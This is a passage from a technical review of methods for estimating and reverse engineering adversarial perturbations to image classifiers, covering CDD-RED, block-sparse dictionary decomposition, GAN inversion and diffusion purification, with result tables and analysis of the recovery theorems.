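| AutoAttack | 8.81 | 84.69% | 94.58% | 85.53% | 88.39% |
| Feature Attack | 7.99 | 82.90% | 93.25% | 26.97% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein | 11.66 | 92.50% | 97.50% | 35.00% | 37.50% |
| Attacker knows the denoiser | 12.24 | 33.20% | 36.29% | 51.21% | 57.11% |

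CDD-RED transfers well to AutoAttack, perhaps because part of AutoAttack is an improved version of PGD. Changing PGD's step size or removing its random start made little difference.

Against Wasserstein attacks, the method restored 97.5% of clean labels, but its estimates reproduced only 37.5% of the attacker's labels. (Gong and colleagues write that clean alignment is the low figure, but their table shows that it is adversarial alignment.) Denoising-only showed the reverse pattern on CIFAR-10, and the strength of the attack may explain both results. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to disable, so almost any denoiser restores the label. Reproducing the attacker's label is harder, because even a small error in the estimated perturbation can keep it from crossing that boundary.

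Gong and colleagues suggest adding Wasserstein attacks to the training data, but they think better generalisation will need more study. Some attacks may not fit the approach at all. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that cleaning methods designed for additive perturbations do much worse on blur, occlusion and distortion. Their average accuracy on attacked traffic signs was 43.2%, against 70.8% for a method that explicitly models the type of change. Subtraction still yields a δ in such cases, but pixel differences describe changes such as blur poorly.

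CDD-RED performs worst when the attacker knows the denoiser, which is a concern for forensic use. In that case it restored barely a third of clean labels, though it still did better than the two baselines, and its perturbation estimates reproduced just over half of the attacker's labels. Gong and colleagues tested only attacks meant to keep the victim's label wrong, so these figures don't measure how well the method would resist an attacker who tried to mislead an investigator by causing a false estimate.

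### Partial perturbations

All of the training images carried a full, successful attack. To see whether the denoiser measures the perturbation or just removes a typical amount, Gong and colleagues added only a fraction p of it to the clean image:

x′ᵖ = x + p(x′ − x)

Gong et al. varied p from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. A good estimator should return smaller perturbations as p decreases, and almost none at p = 0.

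Denoised smoothing greatly overestimated the perturbation. Its pixel errors in the other experiments also suggest this. On ImageNet they stayed between about 16 and 22 across attacks, while those of denoising-only varied from 5.5 to 15.5. Much of the perturbation that denoised smoothing estimates is probably a change it makes to every image. CDD-RED's estimates followed the true amount more closely, both in size and in their effect on the victim model, but denoising-only had lower pixel error when p was below 40%.

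The denoiser also worked on unattacked images. Gong and colleagues tested it on an equal mix of attacked images, clean images and images with random noise. The classifier labelled 63.08% of them correctly before denoising and 89.11% after CDD-RED, compared with 88.26% after denoised smoothing and 72.45% after denoising-only. If a detector wrongly flagged an unattacked image, denoising it would therefore do limited harm to the predicted label, but could still produce a spurious perturbation, as JPEG compression does.

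### Matching an attack to a library

Gong and colleagues also used the estimates to find the known attack most similar to a new one. Starting from the new adversarial example z′, the defender:

1. estimates the clean image, D(z′), and the perturbation, δ̂_new = z′ − D(z′);
2. attacks D(z′) with each method i in a library, which gives an image x′ᵢ;
3. passes each x′ᵢ through the denoiser to get δ̂ᵢ = x′ᵢ − D(x′ᵢ);
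4. chooses the attack whose δ̂ᵢ has the highest cosine similarity with δ̂_new.

The defender made the library perturbations herself, so she could compare δ̂_new with them directly. Passing them through the denoiser first gives both sides of the comparison similar distortions, but errors that depend on the photograph and not on the attack then make every candidate look more similar.

In Gong and colleagues' example, the new attack is PGD on AlexNet, a network missing from the library. The closest match was PGD on VGG19. They point out that AlexNet and VGG19 have similar designs, with no shortcut connections between layers, unlike the ResNets in the library. The match is plausible, but one example is not enough to tell how often the procedure would be right. PGD's random start should make matching harder, because repeated runs can give very different perturbations.

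Gong and colleagues also made a broader comparison, using the victims' outputs instead of pixels. For each pair of the 15 combinations of attack and victim, they calculated how similar the class rankings were for the two sets of adversarial examples. FGSM examples had similar rankings whichever network they came from, which is consistent with the trouble Goebel and colleagues had telling the victims of FGSM attacks apart. The pattern of similarities was much the same when Gong and colleagues replaced one set in each pair with CDD-RED's reconstructions.

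## Sparse decomposition with recovery conditions (Thaker et al., 2022)

CDD-RED returns an estimate for any image, with no indication of whether the estimate is right. Thaker and colleagues wanted a method with a guarantee. They replace the trained denoiser with a collection of clean images and a collection of known attacks, and look for a sparse combination of the two that adds up to x′. Their theorems give conditions under which this combination identifies the image's true class and the type of attack.

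### Two dictionaries

A dictionary, in this field, is a matrix of example signals, and each of its columns is an atom. The model uses two of them:

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

The atoms of D_s are clean training images, with one block of atoms per class. To build D_a, the defender attacks the same images with each type of attack she wants to recognise and gives each combination of class and attack type its own block. Thaker and colleagues used three types, PGD under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so for the ten digits of MNIST, D_s has 10 blocks and D_a has 30. Every atom has length 1. The lists c_s and c_a hold the coefficients, D_s c_s is the estimated clean image, and D_a c_a is the estimated perturbation.

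An attacked picture of a 7 should need only two blocks, one with images of 7s and one with attacks of a single type on 7s. A list of coefficients is block-sparse if all but a few of its blocks are zero, even if most of its coefficients are non-zero. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) gives an example with 2 non-zero blocks out of 100, in which 200 of the 298 coefficients are non-zero. The paper also uses block sparsity to recognise faces, with one block of photographs per person.

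Finding the combination with the fewest blocks would mean trying every selection of blocks. Thaker and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute, the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm:

minimise Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂ subject to x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

Here i runs over classes and j over attack types. The norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the coefficient blocks. Coefficients of 3 and 4 give a norm of 5 if they are in the same block and 7 if they are in different blocks, so the objective favours solutions with few nonzero blocks. The objective is also convex, so a solver can find the global minimum efficiently.

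Earlier theory showed that solving a similar problem recovers a signal and its corruption exactly if both have few non-zero entries. An ℓ∞ attack changes nearly every pixel, so that theory does not apply directly. However, a perturbation that changes every pixel can still be represented using only one block of an attack dictionary.

### Why an attack should be a blend of other attacks

The model assumes that an attack on a new image is a weighted sum of attacks of the same type on training images. Thaker and colleagues justify this for ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network is an affine function, f(x) = Pᵀx + q. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own P and q. Within a region, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as

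∇ₓL = P ∇_z L

where z is the network's output. P has one column per class, so every gradient in the region is a combination of the same few columns. If the region contains enough training images, their gradients span the gradient at a new image.

The number of training images needed in a region depends on the number of classes. Thaker and colleagues write that one image of the right class is sufficient, which is true with two classes because all gradients for a given label in a region point the same way. With r classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradients can span up to r − 1 dimensions (9 for MNIST and 37 for a face dataset with 38 classes). The argument also assumes that all training images in a region belong to one class. Thaker and colleagues cite work on training networks to have large regions, but they trained their own networks in the ordinary way and do not report how many images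 share a region.

A more serious gap is that the argument covers gradients, and only the ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient. Suppose the gradient at a test image is the sum of the gradients at two training images:

| | Training image A | Training image B | Test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| ℓ∞ step, divided by ε | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
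| ℓ1 step, divided by ε | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

No combination of the two ℓ∞ training steps gives (1, 1, 1), because the outer entries of any combination have opposite signs. Combinations of the ℓ1 training steps leave the middle pixel unchanged. PGD adds a further complication because its steps may cross into other regions. In their conference slides, Thaker and colleagues describe the result as covering gradient-based attacks in general, but the argument doesn't establish a claim that broad.

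Unlike with CDD-RED, the defender also needs the victim model, because she has to compute attacks against it to fill D_a.

### A two-dimensional example

In a toy example, each image has two pixels and belongs to one of two classes. The only atom of class 1 is (1, 0), the only atom of class 2 is (0, 1), and the only attack atom, computed on class 1, is a = (0.6, 0.8). The clean input is x = (1, 0), and the attacker adds either 0.1a or −0.1a to it.

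| | δ = +0.1a | δ = −0.1a |
|---|---|---|
| Received input x′ | (1.06, 0.08) | (0.94, −0.08) |
| Cost of the true decomposition | 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 |
| Cost with the two class atoms only | 1.06 + 0.08 = 1.14 | 0.94 + 0.08 = 1.02 |
| Cheapest decomposition | The true one | The two class atoms |

In each column, no mixture of all three atoms has a lower objective value than the better of the two options. For δ = +0.1a, the method finds the true decomposition. For δ = −0.1a, it decomposes x′ into 0.94 of class 1 and −0.08 of class 2, with no attack.

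The outcomes differ because the negative attack partly cancels the image. Using the attack atom adds 0.10 to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for either attack. For the negative attack, replacing −0.1a with class atoms reduces the class 1 coefficient by 0.06 and adds a class 2 coefficient of size 0.08, so the sum rises by only 0.02. For the positive attack, the same replacement increases both class coefficients, and the sum rises by 0.14.

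Reducing the weight on attack atoms lets the method recover δ = −0.1a, but also makes it misread a clean image of class 2. Both happen whenever each unit of a has a weight w below 0.2 instead of 1. With w = 0.15, explaining (0, 1) as 1.25a − 0.75(1, 0) gives an objective value of 0.94, against 1 for the correct explanation. The objective doesn't limit the attack to a plausible budget, so the method would report an attack 1.25 units long on a negative image of class 1.

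In a real two-class problem, an attacker would have little reason to use −a, because it lowers the loss if a raises it. With more classes, the gradient at a new image may be a combination of training gradients with some negative coefficients. The theory covers both signs because it describes attacks by the subspace that their atoms span.

Even the failed decomposition can yield the correct class. Thaker and colleagues pick the class whose atoms, together with the estimated attack, leave the smallest remainder, which here is class 1. But the estimated perturbation D_a c_a is zero, an error of 100%. Subtracting the class 1 part from x′ instead gives an estimate of (0, −0.08). The true perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08), so the error is 60% of the true perturbation's length.

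### A condition on every signal in the subspace

Thaker and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 states exactly when the method works for a whole subspace of signals. Let the true class be i and the true attack type j. The correct blocks are D_s[i] and D_a[i][j], and S is the combined subspace, the set of all sums of a vector from one block's span and a vector from the other's. The two spans may meet only at zero. The method then identifies the class and attack type for every x′ in S if and only if every non-zero x′ in S satisfies

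‖ĉ_s‖₁,₂ + ‖ĉ_a‖₁,₂ < ‖c̃_s‖₁,₂ + ‖c̃_a‖₁,₂

The left side is the smallest objective value possible when x′ is built from the correct blocks alone. The right side is the same quantity for the wrong blocks, and it is infinite if they cannot produce x′. The wrong blocks are the images of all other classes and all attacks of other types. The paper's formula leaves attacks of type j on other classes out of both groups. A solution can use those blocks too, so they must be counted as wrong for the guarantee to hold.

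The two-dimensional example shows that checking this inequality only for the x′ that the defender received does not guarantee recovery. The only wrong atom, (0, 1), cannot produce (0.94, −0.08) by itself, so the right side is infinite and the inequality holds. Recovery still fails because the optimal solution mixes the correct atom (1, 0) with the wrong atom (0, 1).

The inequality fails for x̃ = (0, −0.08), the part that the wrong atom contributes. The wrong atom produces it with an objective value of 0.08, while the correct atoms produce it as −0.1a + 0.06(1, 0), with a value of 0.16. The proof of the proposition uses the same comparison. If a solution uses wrong blocks, their total contribution lies in S, because x′ and the correct part both do. If the correct blocks could always produce that contribution with a lower objective value, substituting them would lower the total, so the original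 solution could not have minimized the objective. The condition therefore has to hold for every signal in S, even signals such as (0, −0.08) that no camera or attacker would produce.

A dictionary can fail this test and still give the right answer for particular inputs, as it did for δ = +0.1a. *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (Robinson, Vidal and You, 2019) distinguishes "instance recovery", which concerns one given signal, from "universal recovery", which concerns every signal in a subspace. Thaker and colleagues' conditions are for universal recovery. Robinson and colleagues derive weaker conditions for instance recovery, in the simpler setting where every atom is its own block.

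### From costs to angles

The inequality can't be checked one signal at a time because S contains infinitely many signals, as Elhamifar and Vidal note about their own version. Thaker and colleagues' Theorem 5.5 replaces the inequality with a comparison of two angles. They adapted both the inequality and the angle comparison from the theory of sparse representations, including *Subspace-Sparse Representation* (2015).

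The angular distance measures how far a direction v, of length 1, is from the nearest block of a dictionary D with m atoms per block:

θ(v, D) = arccos( maxᵢ ‖D[i]ᵀv‖₂ / √m )

The quantity inside the maximum is the root-mean-square cosine of the angles between v and the atoms of block i. With one atom per block, θ is the ordinary angle between v and the nearest atom, counting an atom and its negative as the same. The covering radius γ(D) is the largest angular distance from D to any direction in its span. It is small if the atoms are spread well over that span.

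The theorem guarantees the correct class and attack type if

γ(D_correct) < θ(S, D_wrong)

where θ(S, D_wrong) is the smallest angular distance between any signal in S and the wrong blocks. The correct atoms must cover their subspace more closely than any wrong block approaches it. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) illustrates the two ways this can go wrong in a related problem. Either the subspaces are too close together, or the examples in the correct one nearly all point in the same direction.

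The proof bounds the two objective values from Proposition 5.1. Dividing every atom by √m scales all objective values equally. After this rescaling, the correct blocks can produce x′ with a value of at most ‖x′‖/cos γ, and the wrong blocks need at least ‖x′‖/cos θ. If γ is smaller than θ, the correct blocks therefore achieve the lower value.

In the example, the correct atoms point at 0° and 53.1°. With their negatives, the widest gap between neighbours is 126.9°, so the covering radius is half of that, 63.4°. The wrong atom (0, 1) lies in the same plane, at an angle of 0° to it, so the condition fails. If the wrong atom pointed out of the plane into a third dimension, the theorem would require an angle of more than 63.4° to the plane. Any nonzero angle would be enough, because no other atom could cancel the out-of-plane component. The condition is therefore sufficient but can be much stricter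 than necessary.

Theorem 5.8 relaxes the condition by measuring the distance to the wrong blocks only from certain "dual points" in S. With one atom per block, these are the corners of the region of vectors in S whose inner product with every correct atom is between −1 and 1. The example has four dual points, ±(1, 0.5) and ±(1, −2). The second pair is 26.6° from the wrong atom's line, less than the required 63.4°, so the relaxed condition also fails.

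### What exact recovery of δ would take

All of these results guarantee the correct class and attack type, but not that the estimated perturbation equals the true one. Robinson and colleagues stress the same distinction for their problem, where recovery counts as successful if all the non-zero coefficients belong to atoms in the right subspace, whatever their values.

Different coefficients do no harm by themselves. If a block holds 64 photographs of a face that varies in only nine dimensions, many combinations of photographs give the same picture. An investigator needs the vector D_a c_a to be right, not the individual coefficients. For that, three things must be true in addition to the solution using only the correct blocks:

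- The clean image must lie exactly in the span of its class block.
- The true perturbation must lie exactly in the span of its attack block.
- The two spans must meet only at zero, so that x′ splits between them in just one way.

Proposition 5.1 assumes the third, and the model assumes the others, so exact recovery follows from the proposition under these idealised assumptions. Real images and attacks only approximately fit their blocks, and a misfit can have a larger effect when the angle between the two spans is smaller. At an angle φ, a misfit of length η within the combined subspace can change the estimated perturbation by up to η/sin φ. This bound is 1.25η at the example's 53.1° and about 11.5η at 5°. If the misfit is as long as δ, the estimate can be useless even when the class and attack type are right.

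Elhamifar and Vidal give a condition under which a signal's blocks and their contributions are unique. For signals built from k blocks, no 2k blocks may contain non-zero contributions that add up to zero. An attacked image uses k = 2 blocks, so any four blocks have to be linearly independent. Thaker and colleagues limited each block to 200 atoms. If the atoms within each MNIST block are linearly independent, four independent blocks would need 800 dimensions, but an MNIST image has only 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Some inputs must then have two valid explanations, each with its own class and its own attack.

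*Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) gives a stronger condition that guarantees recovery of the coefficients too. Every combination of 2k blocks must have roughly the same Euclidean length as its coefficient vector. Two nearly identical photographs in a block violate this condition, because subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing, even though the coefficients are 1 and −1.

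### Solving the problem in practice

The exact equation x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a is too strict for real data, so Thaker and colleagues allow a remainder and solve

minimise ½‖x′ − D_s c_s − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ_s Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + λ_a Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂

The weights λ_s and λ_a are hard to choose. If they are too high, all coefficients are zero, and if they are too low, the solution uses too many blocks. The dictionaries are also large, with up to 8,000 atoms for MNIST.

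An "active-set homotopy" algorithm deals with both problems. It starts with no blocks and treats all of x′ as the remainder. In each round, it finds the image block and the attack block that best match the remainder and adds them to the active set. It then sets each weight to a fixed fraction of the strength of the corresponding best match, solves the problem using only the active blocks, and computes a new remainder. The weights shrink as the remainder shrinks. The algorithm stops when the active set no longer grows.

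The recovery theorems apply to the exact problem with equal weights, not to this version. The penalties also pull coefficients towards zero, as in the compressed-sensing method that Nicholson and Emanuele tried, so the estimate can miss part of the attack even if it uses the correct blocks.

### Faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Extended Yale B, a set of frontal photographs of 38 people under laboratory lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal explain that faces suit the model because images of one face in a fixed pose under varying light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace, although each photograph in the set has 32,256 pixels.

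The table compares the undefended victim network with a decomposition that uses only the image dictionary and one that uses both dictionaries. "Denoised" means the victim network classified the reconstructed image D_s[i]c_s[i]. The last column gives the share of images for which the method correctly identified which of the three attack types was used.

| | Victim network | Images only | Both dictionaries | Denoised | Attack type |
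|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, ℓ∞ | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 93% | 52% |
| Yale B, ℓ2 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| Yale B, ℓ1 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 93% | 39% |
| Yale B, average | 24.3% | 70.3% | 96.3% | 91% | 55.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.03% | 54% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 44.1% | 76% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 46% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 42.0% | 75% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 36.6% |
| MNIST, average | 28.7% | 68.3% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 51.9% |

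The decomposition identifies the correct person or digit far more often than the attacked network does. On Yale B, its accuracy is 96.3%, the same as the network's on clean photographs. Much of the gain comes from the image dictionary alone, perhaps because an attack on one network has no special effect on a comparison with training images. But the attack dictionary does improve the reconstruction. On Yale B, the network recognised 2% of faces reconstructed with the image dictionary alone and 91% of those reconstructed with both dictionaries.

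On MNIST, Thaker and colleagues also compared their method with networks trained on attacked images. The best network trained on all three attack types averaged 67.8% accuracy, 15 points below the decomposition. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks averaged 73.6% and beat the decomposition on those attacks, 90.3% to 77.3%. The comparison may favour the decomposition, because researchers usually test networks like these with attacks computed against them, and Thaker and colleagues report no attacks designed to defeat the decomposition.

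Identifying the attack type went much worse. On ℓ1 attacks the method scored 39% and 36.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. Judging by the three-pixel table above, one reason may be that an ℓ1 attack on a new image can change pixels that it didn't change in any training image. Distinguishing ℓ2 from ℓ∞ attacks is difficult because both follow the same gradient. For the gradient (6, −3, 2) from the start of the report, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps are only 25° apart. In high dimensions, the angle is about 37° if the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve.

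Attack size also affects the results. The ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST had a budget of 0.3, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, while the ℓ2 attacks had a budget of 2. When Thaker and colleagues varied the budget of the test attacks on MNIST, larger attacks made the attack type easier to identify but the digit harder to recognise. For Yale B, the paper gives the ℓ∞ budget as 0.02 in one place and 0.1 in another, so the strength of that attack is uncertain.

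They then tried three attacks not in the dictionary. MIM is an ℓ∞ attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, and DDN, like CW, searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation.

| MNIST | Images only | Both dictionaries | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM (ℓ∞) | 59.5% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| CW (ℓ2) | 89.1% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| DDN (ℓ2) | 88.8% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Average | 79.1% | 82.9% | 65.7% |

The method identified the norm of these unfamiliar attacks more often than that of the PGD attacks in its dictionary. The lack of ℓ1 attacks in the new set explains only part of the difference, because the PGD results would average only 55.1% with the same mix of one ℓ∞ and two ℓ2 attacks. Combinations of PGD perturbations evidently resemble other attacks under the same norm. However, using the attack dictionary made digit recognition slightly less accurate on both ℓ2 attacks.

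Thaker et al. report only accuracies, not the error ‖δ̂ − δ‖. As with CDD-RED, high accuracy on denoised images does not rule out a large error in the estimated perturbation. A digit rebuilt from other people's handwriting will also lack some quirks of the original, and these end up in the estimated attack or the remainder.

### Do real images meet the conditions?

Thaker and colleagues chose Yale B because they consider their modelling assumptions satisfied there, but they did not compute the covering radius or the angular distances for either dataset. The method identifies the correct attack type in about half of cases. It would do so every time if the model were exact, the theorem's condition held and the solver found the exact minimum, so at least one of these conditions fails.

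A rough calculation suggests that raw photographs cannot meet the condition in Theorem 5.5. For any set of perpendicular directions that spans S, each block's squared root-mean-square cosines with those directions add up to at most 1. The total for the two correct blocks is therefore at most 2, so if S has d dimensions, at least one direction has a root-mean-square cosine of at most √(2/d) with both blocks. A nine-dimensional face subspace plus a single attack dimension gives d = 10 and a bound of about 0.45. The theorem then requires every other person's block to have a root-mean-square cosine below 0.45 with every signal in S, including the clean photographs.

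Photographs rarely differ that much, because they have no negative pixel values. If two unrelated images each have a pixel standard deviation of half the mean, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Faces in the same pose should be more alike than unrelated images, though deep shadows reduce the cosine. Elhamifar and Vidal also report that the subspaces of different people in this dataset are close together. They derived a simpler test for a related objective that only requires the smallest angle between any two blocks' subspaces. For k = 2, that angle has to exceed 70.5°, so close subspaces fail this test too.

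A defender who runs the method on a suspicious photograph does not get a proof that its answer is correct. The answer may still be correct, because the conditions in Theorem 5.5 are only sufficient. The relaxed version in Theorem 5.8 might hold where the stricter one fails, and universal conditions must hold even for many signals that never occur.

### Why natural images are harder

Applying the method to ordinary photographs would take a lot of memory and computation. An ImageNet-sized dictionary with 1,000 classes, three attack types and 200 atoms per block would have 800,000 atoms of 150,528 values each, or about 480 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The active set reduces the computation in each subproblem, but the algorithm still has to compare the remainder with every block.

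A deeper problem is that the dictionary fits the images poorly. A photograph of a dog in a garden is not close to a weighted sum of 200 other dog photographs, because the photographs differ in the dog's position, pose and background. The remaining error would be much larger than the perturbation. To isolate a perturbation as small as DeepFool's, a dictionary would have to reproduce a new photograph to within a small fraction of one percent.

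Thaker and colleagues argue that the model is more flexible than a single subspace per class, because different inputs can use different blocks. The MNIST results show that it can work when a class is not a linear subspace. They also suggest representing images by learned features, in which classes may be closer to linear subspaces. This could help identify the class and perhaps the attack type, but it would make δ harder to recover, because a nonlinear feature map φ does not generally satisfy φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + φ(δ), and the defender would have to translate the estimated change in features back into pixels. Later work keeps the attack dictionary in pixel space and replaces the dictionary of images with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images.

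## Generative models of clean images: GAN inversion and diffusion

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, keep the attack dictionary from their 2022 method but replace the dictionary of clean images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the other network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, the defender keeps only the generator and models the clean image as x = G(z). Finding the z that reproduces a given image is called GAN inversion.

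A small change in z can turn a dog's head, so the generator can represent images that no linear dictionary of reasonable size could.

### Fitting the image and the attack together

The new objective is

minimise over z and c_a: ‖x′ − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂

G(z) replaces D_s c_s as the estimated clean image. Because G is a neural network, the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck in a poor solution.

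The algorithm alternates between two updates. Let r = x′ − G(z) − D_a c_a be the current remainder, η a step size, and J the matrix of derivatives of each pixel of G(z) with respect to each entry of z.

1. z ← z + 2η Jᵀr
2. c_a ← shrink(c_a + 2η D_aᵀr)

The shrink operation reduces the length of each block of coefficients by a fixed amount and sets blocks shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 1, the block (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2) and the block (0.6, 0.3) becomes (0, 0).

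Thaker and colleagues ran 500 rounds of these updates. To get a good starting point, they first fitted G(z) to the attacked image alone, as in an earlier defence called Defense-GAN. For MNIST, they ran this initial fit from ten random values of z and kept the best result. The victim network then classifies the final G(z), and the predicted attack type is the one whose block leaves the smallest remainder.

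### When the updates converge

Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. With a factor of 0.9, 100 rounds would reduce it to less than 0.003% of its initial value. The main theorem covers the case λ = 0 and assumes that some pair (z\*, c_a\*) fits the attacked image exactly. Let E = ‖z − z\*‖² + ‖c_a − c_a\*‖² be the squared distance from that pair. The theorem also requires that:

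- The generator's activation functions are smooth.
- At every point the algorithm visits, the squared length of the loss gradient is at least μ²E for some μ > 0. This "local error bound" rules out flat regions away from the solution.
- μ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss. If the curvature ranges from −ν to ρ, the proof needs μ to exceed about 1.9√(ρν), and η to lie within a certain range.

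Each round then multiplies E by at most

1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2) + 4ην

With ρ = 1, μ = 0.5 and η = 1, this factor is 0.75 if ν = 0 and 0.83 if ν = 0.02. If ν exceeds about 0.07, no step size satisfies the theorem's conditions.

Thaker and colleagues checked the error bound on small artificial generators, for which they knew z\*. They found positive values of μ, and the algorithm reached the correct solution every time. These generators used an activation function with a kink, so they don't meet the smoothness assumption. The same check is impossible for real photographs because their z\* is unknown.

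An exact fit also isn't guaranteed to be the true one. The attack dictionary for MNIST has 6,000 atoms, but an image has only 784 pixels. If the atoms span all possible images, every z has some c_a that makes the remainder zero, and with λ = 0 the objective has the same value for all of these pairs of z and c_a. The error bound fails at the wrong solutions, where the gradient is zero but E is not.

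A positive λ favours sparse attacks, but in that case the second theorem shows only that the objective converges to its minimum at a linear rate. Thaker and colleagues note that the minimiser need not be the true pair. Neither theorem replaces the 2022 conditions for identifying the class and the attack type.

### Digits, clothing and photographs

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), with a different pretrained generator for each dataset. The table compares the 2022 method, which uses an image dictionary, with the new method.

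| | Class: dictionary | Class: generator | Attack type: dictionary | Attack type: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 77.3% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 92.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 85.3% | 89.6% | 46% | 63% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 86.0% | 87.8% | 36.6% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, average | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ | 16% | 63% | 30% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 | 20% | 68% | 55% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ1 | 35% | 68% | 15% | 48% |
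| Fashion-MNIST, average | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15% | 76% | 14% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 18% | 87% | 36% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 18% | 71% | 63% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

On MNIST, the generator hardly improves digit recognition, but with it the method identifies the attack type far more often. Thaker and colleagues attribute this to a smaller error in the estimated clean image, which leaves a cleaner remainder to fit with the attack dictionary. On the other two datasets, the generator greatly improves class recognition.

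The only drop in the attack-type columns, from 63% to 44% for ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, is probably not a real loss of accuracy. The dictionary method averaged 37.7% on that dataset, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so its 63% mostly reflects a tendency to classify attacks as ℓ1.

The 77% for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the stated budget is only 0.05. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that allows a root-mean-square change of less than a quarter of a brightness level. The perturbation would dominate the remainder only if the generator matched the photograph even more closely than that. More likely, the remainder was mostly generator error, and ℓ2 attacks happened to fit such errors best. The budget could also be a misprint, since it is about a seventh of the average perturbation length that Yao and colleagues reported for CW on the same dataset.

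For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy in identifying the attack type remained below 50%. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the victim network, a WideResNet, is the cause, because their argument that new attacks are blends of known ones applies only to simpler networks. Generator error could also lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment used only 100 test images.

### Images the generator cannot produce

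Let G(z°) be the closest image to x that the generator can produce, and e the difference, so that x = G(z°) + e. The attacked image is then

x′ = G(z°) + e + δ

Even with the best possible z, subtracting the generated image from the attacked input leaves e + δ, so a watermark or a scratch on a photograph would look like part of the attack.

The attack dictionary filters out some of this error. If the solver picks the correct block and fits it by least squares, only the part of e that the block can reproduce ends up in the estimate. A CIFAR-10 block has 200 atoms in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so it captures about √(200/3072), or a quarter, of the length of an error in a random direction. Suppose the generator is off by 5% of full brightness in a typical pixel, so e has length about 2.8. A perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 has length at most 1.7, so plain subtraction would have an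 error larger than the perturbation. The fitted estimate would have an error of about 0.7, which is still more than 40% of the length of the largest possible perturbation.

The opposite mistake can happen if the generator can produce part of δ, for example because an attack on a digit resembles a slightly thicker pen stroke. That part then ends up in the reconstructed clean image and is missing from the estimate of δ.

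On MNIST, generator error lowered accuracy even without an attack. The victim network labelled 99% of clean digits correctly, but only 94% after the method replaced them with generated ones. Thaker and colleagues report no pixel error for the images or the perturbations.

### Purification by diffusion

Diffusion models produce more varied and realistic images than most GANs. They learn to remove random noise from images at many noise levels, and can turn pure noise into a new image by removing it gradually. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise,

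x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step to give the purified image x̂. DiffPure needs no examples of attacks and no access to the victim model. Subtracting x̂ from x′ gives an estimated perturbation, although Nie and colleagues designed the method only to restore labels.

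Adding noise provably makes the distribution of attacked images more similar to that of clean images, or leaves the similarity unchanged. Because this result applies to distributions, not individual images, it explains why x̂ should look like some clean image, but not why it should be the one the attacker started from.

A second theorem does concern the individual image. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + (two terms that grow with the amount of noise)

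The bound is lowest with no noise, when x̂ = x′ and the error is exactly ‖δ‖. It therefore never guarantees a smaller error in the perturbation estimate than guessing δ̂ = 0 would give.

### What the residual contains

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far purified images are from the clean originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD with ε = 8/255 and purified them with three samplers: DDPM, the standard version with random noise; one that runs only the noise-removal steps; and DDIM, which removes noise without random draws.

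| Sampler | Distance from x before purification | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 3.4 |
| Noise removal only | 1.149 | 3.078 | 2.7 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 2.6 |

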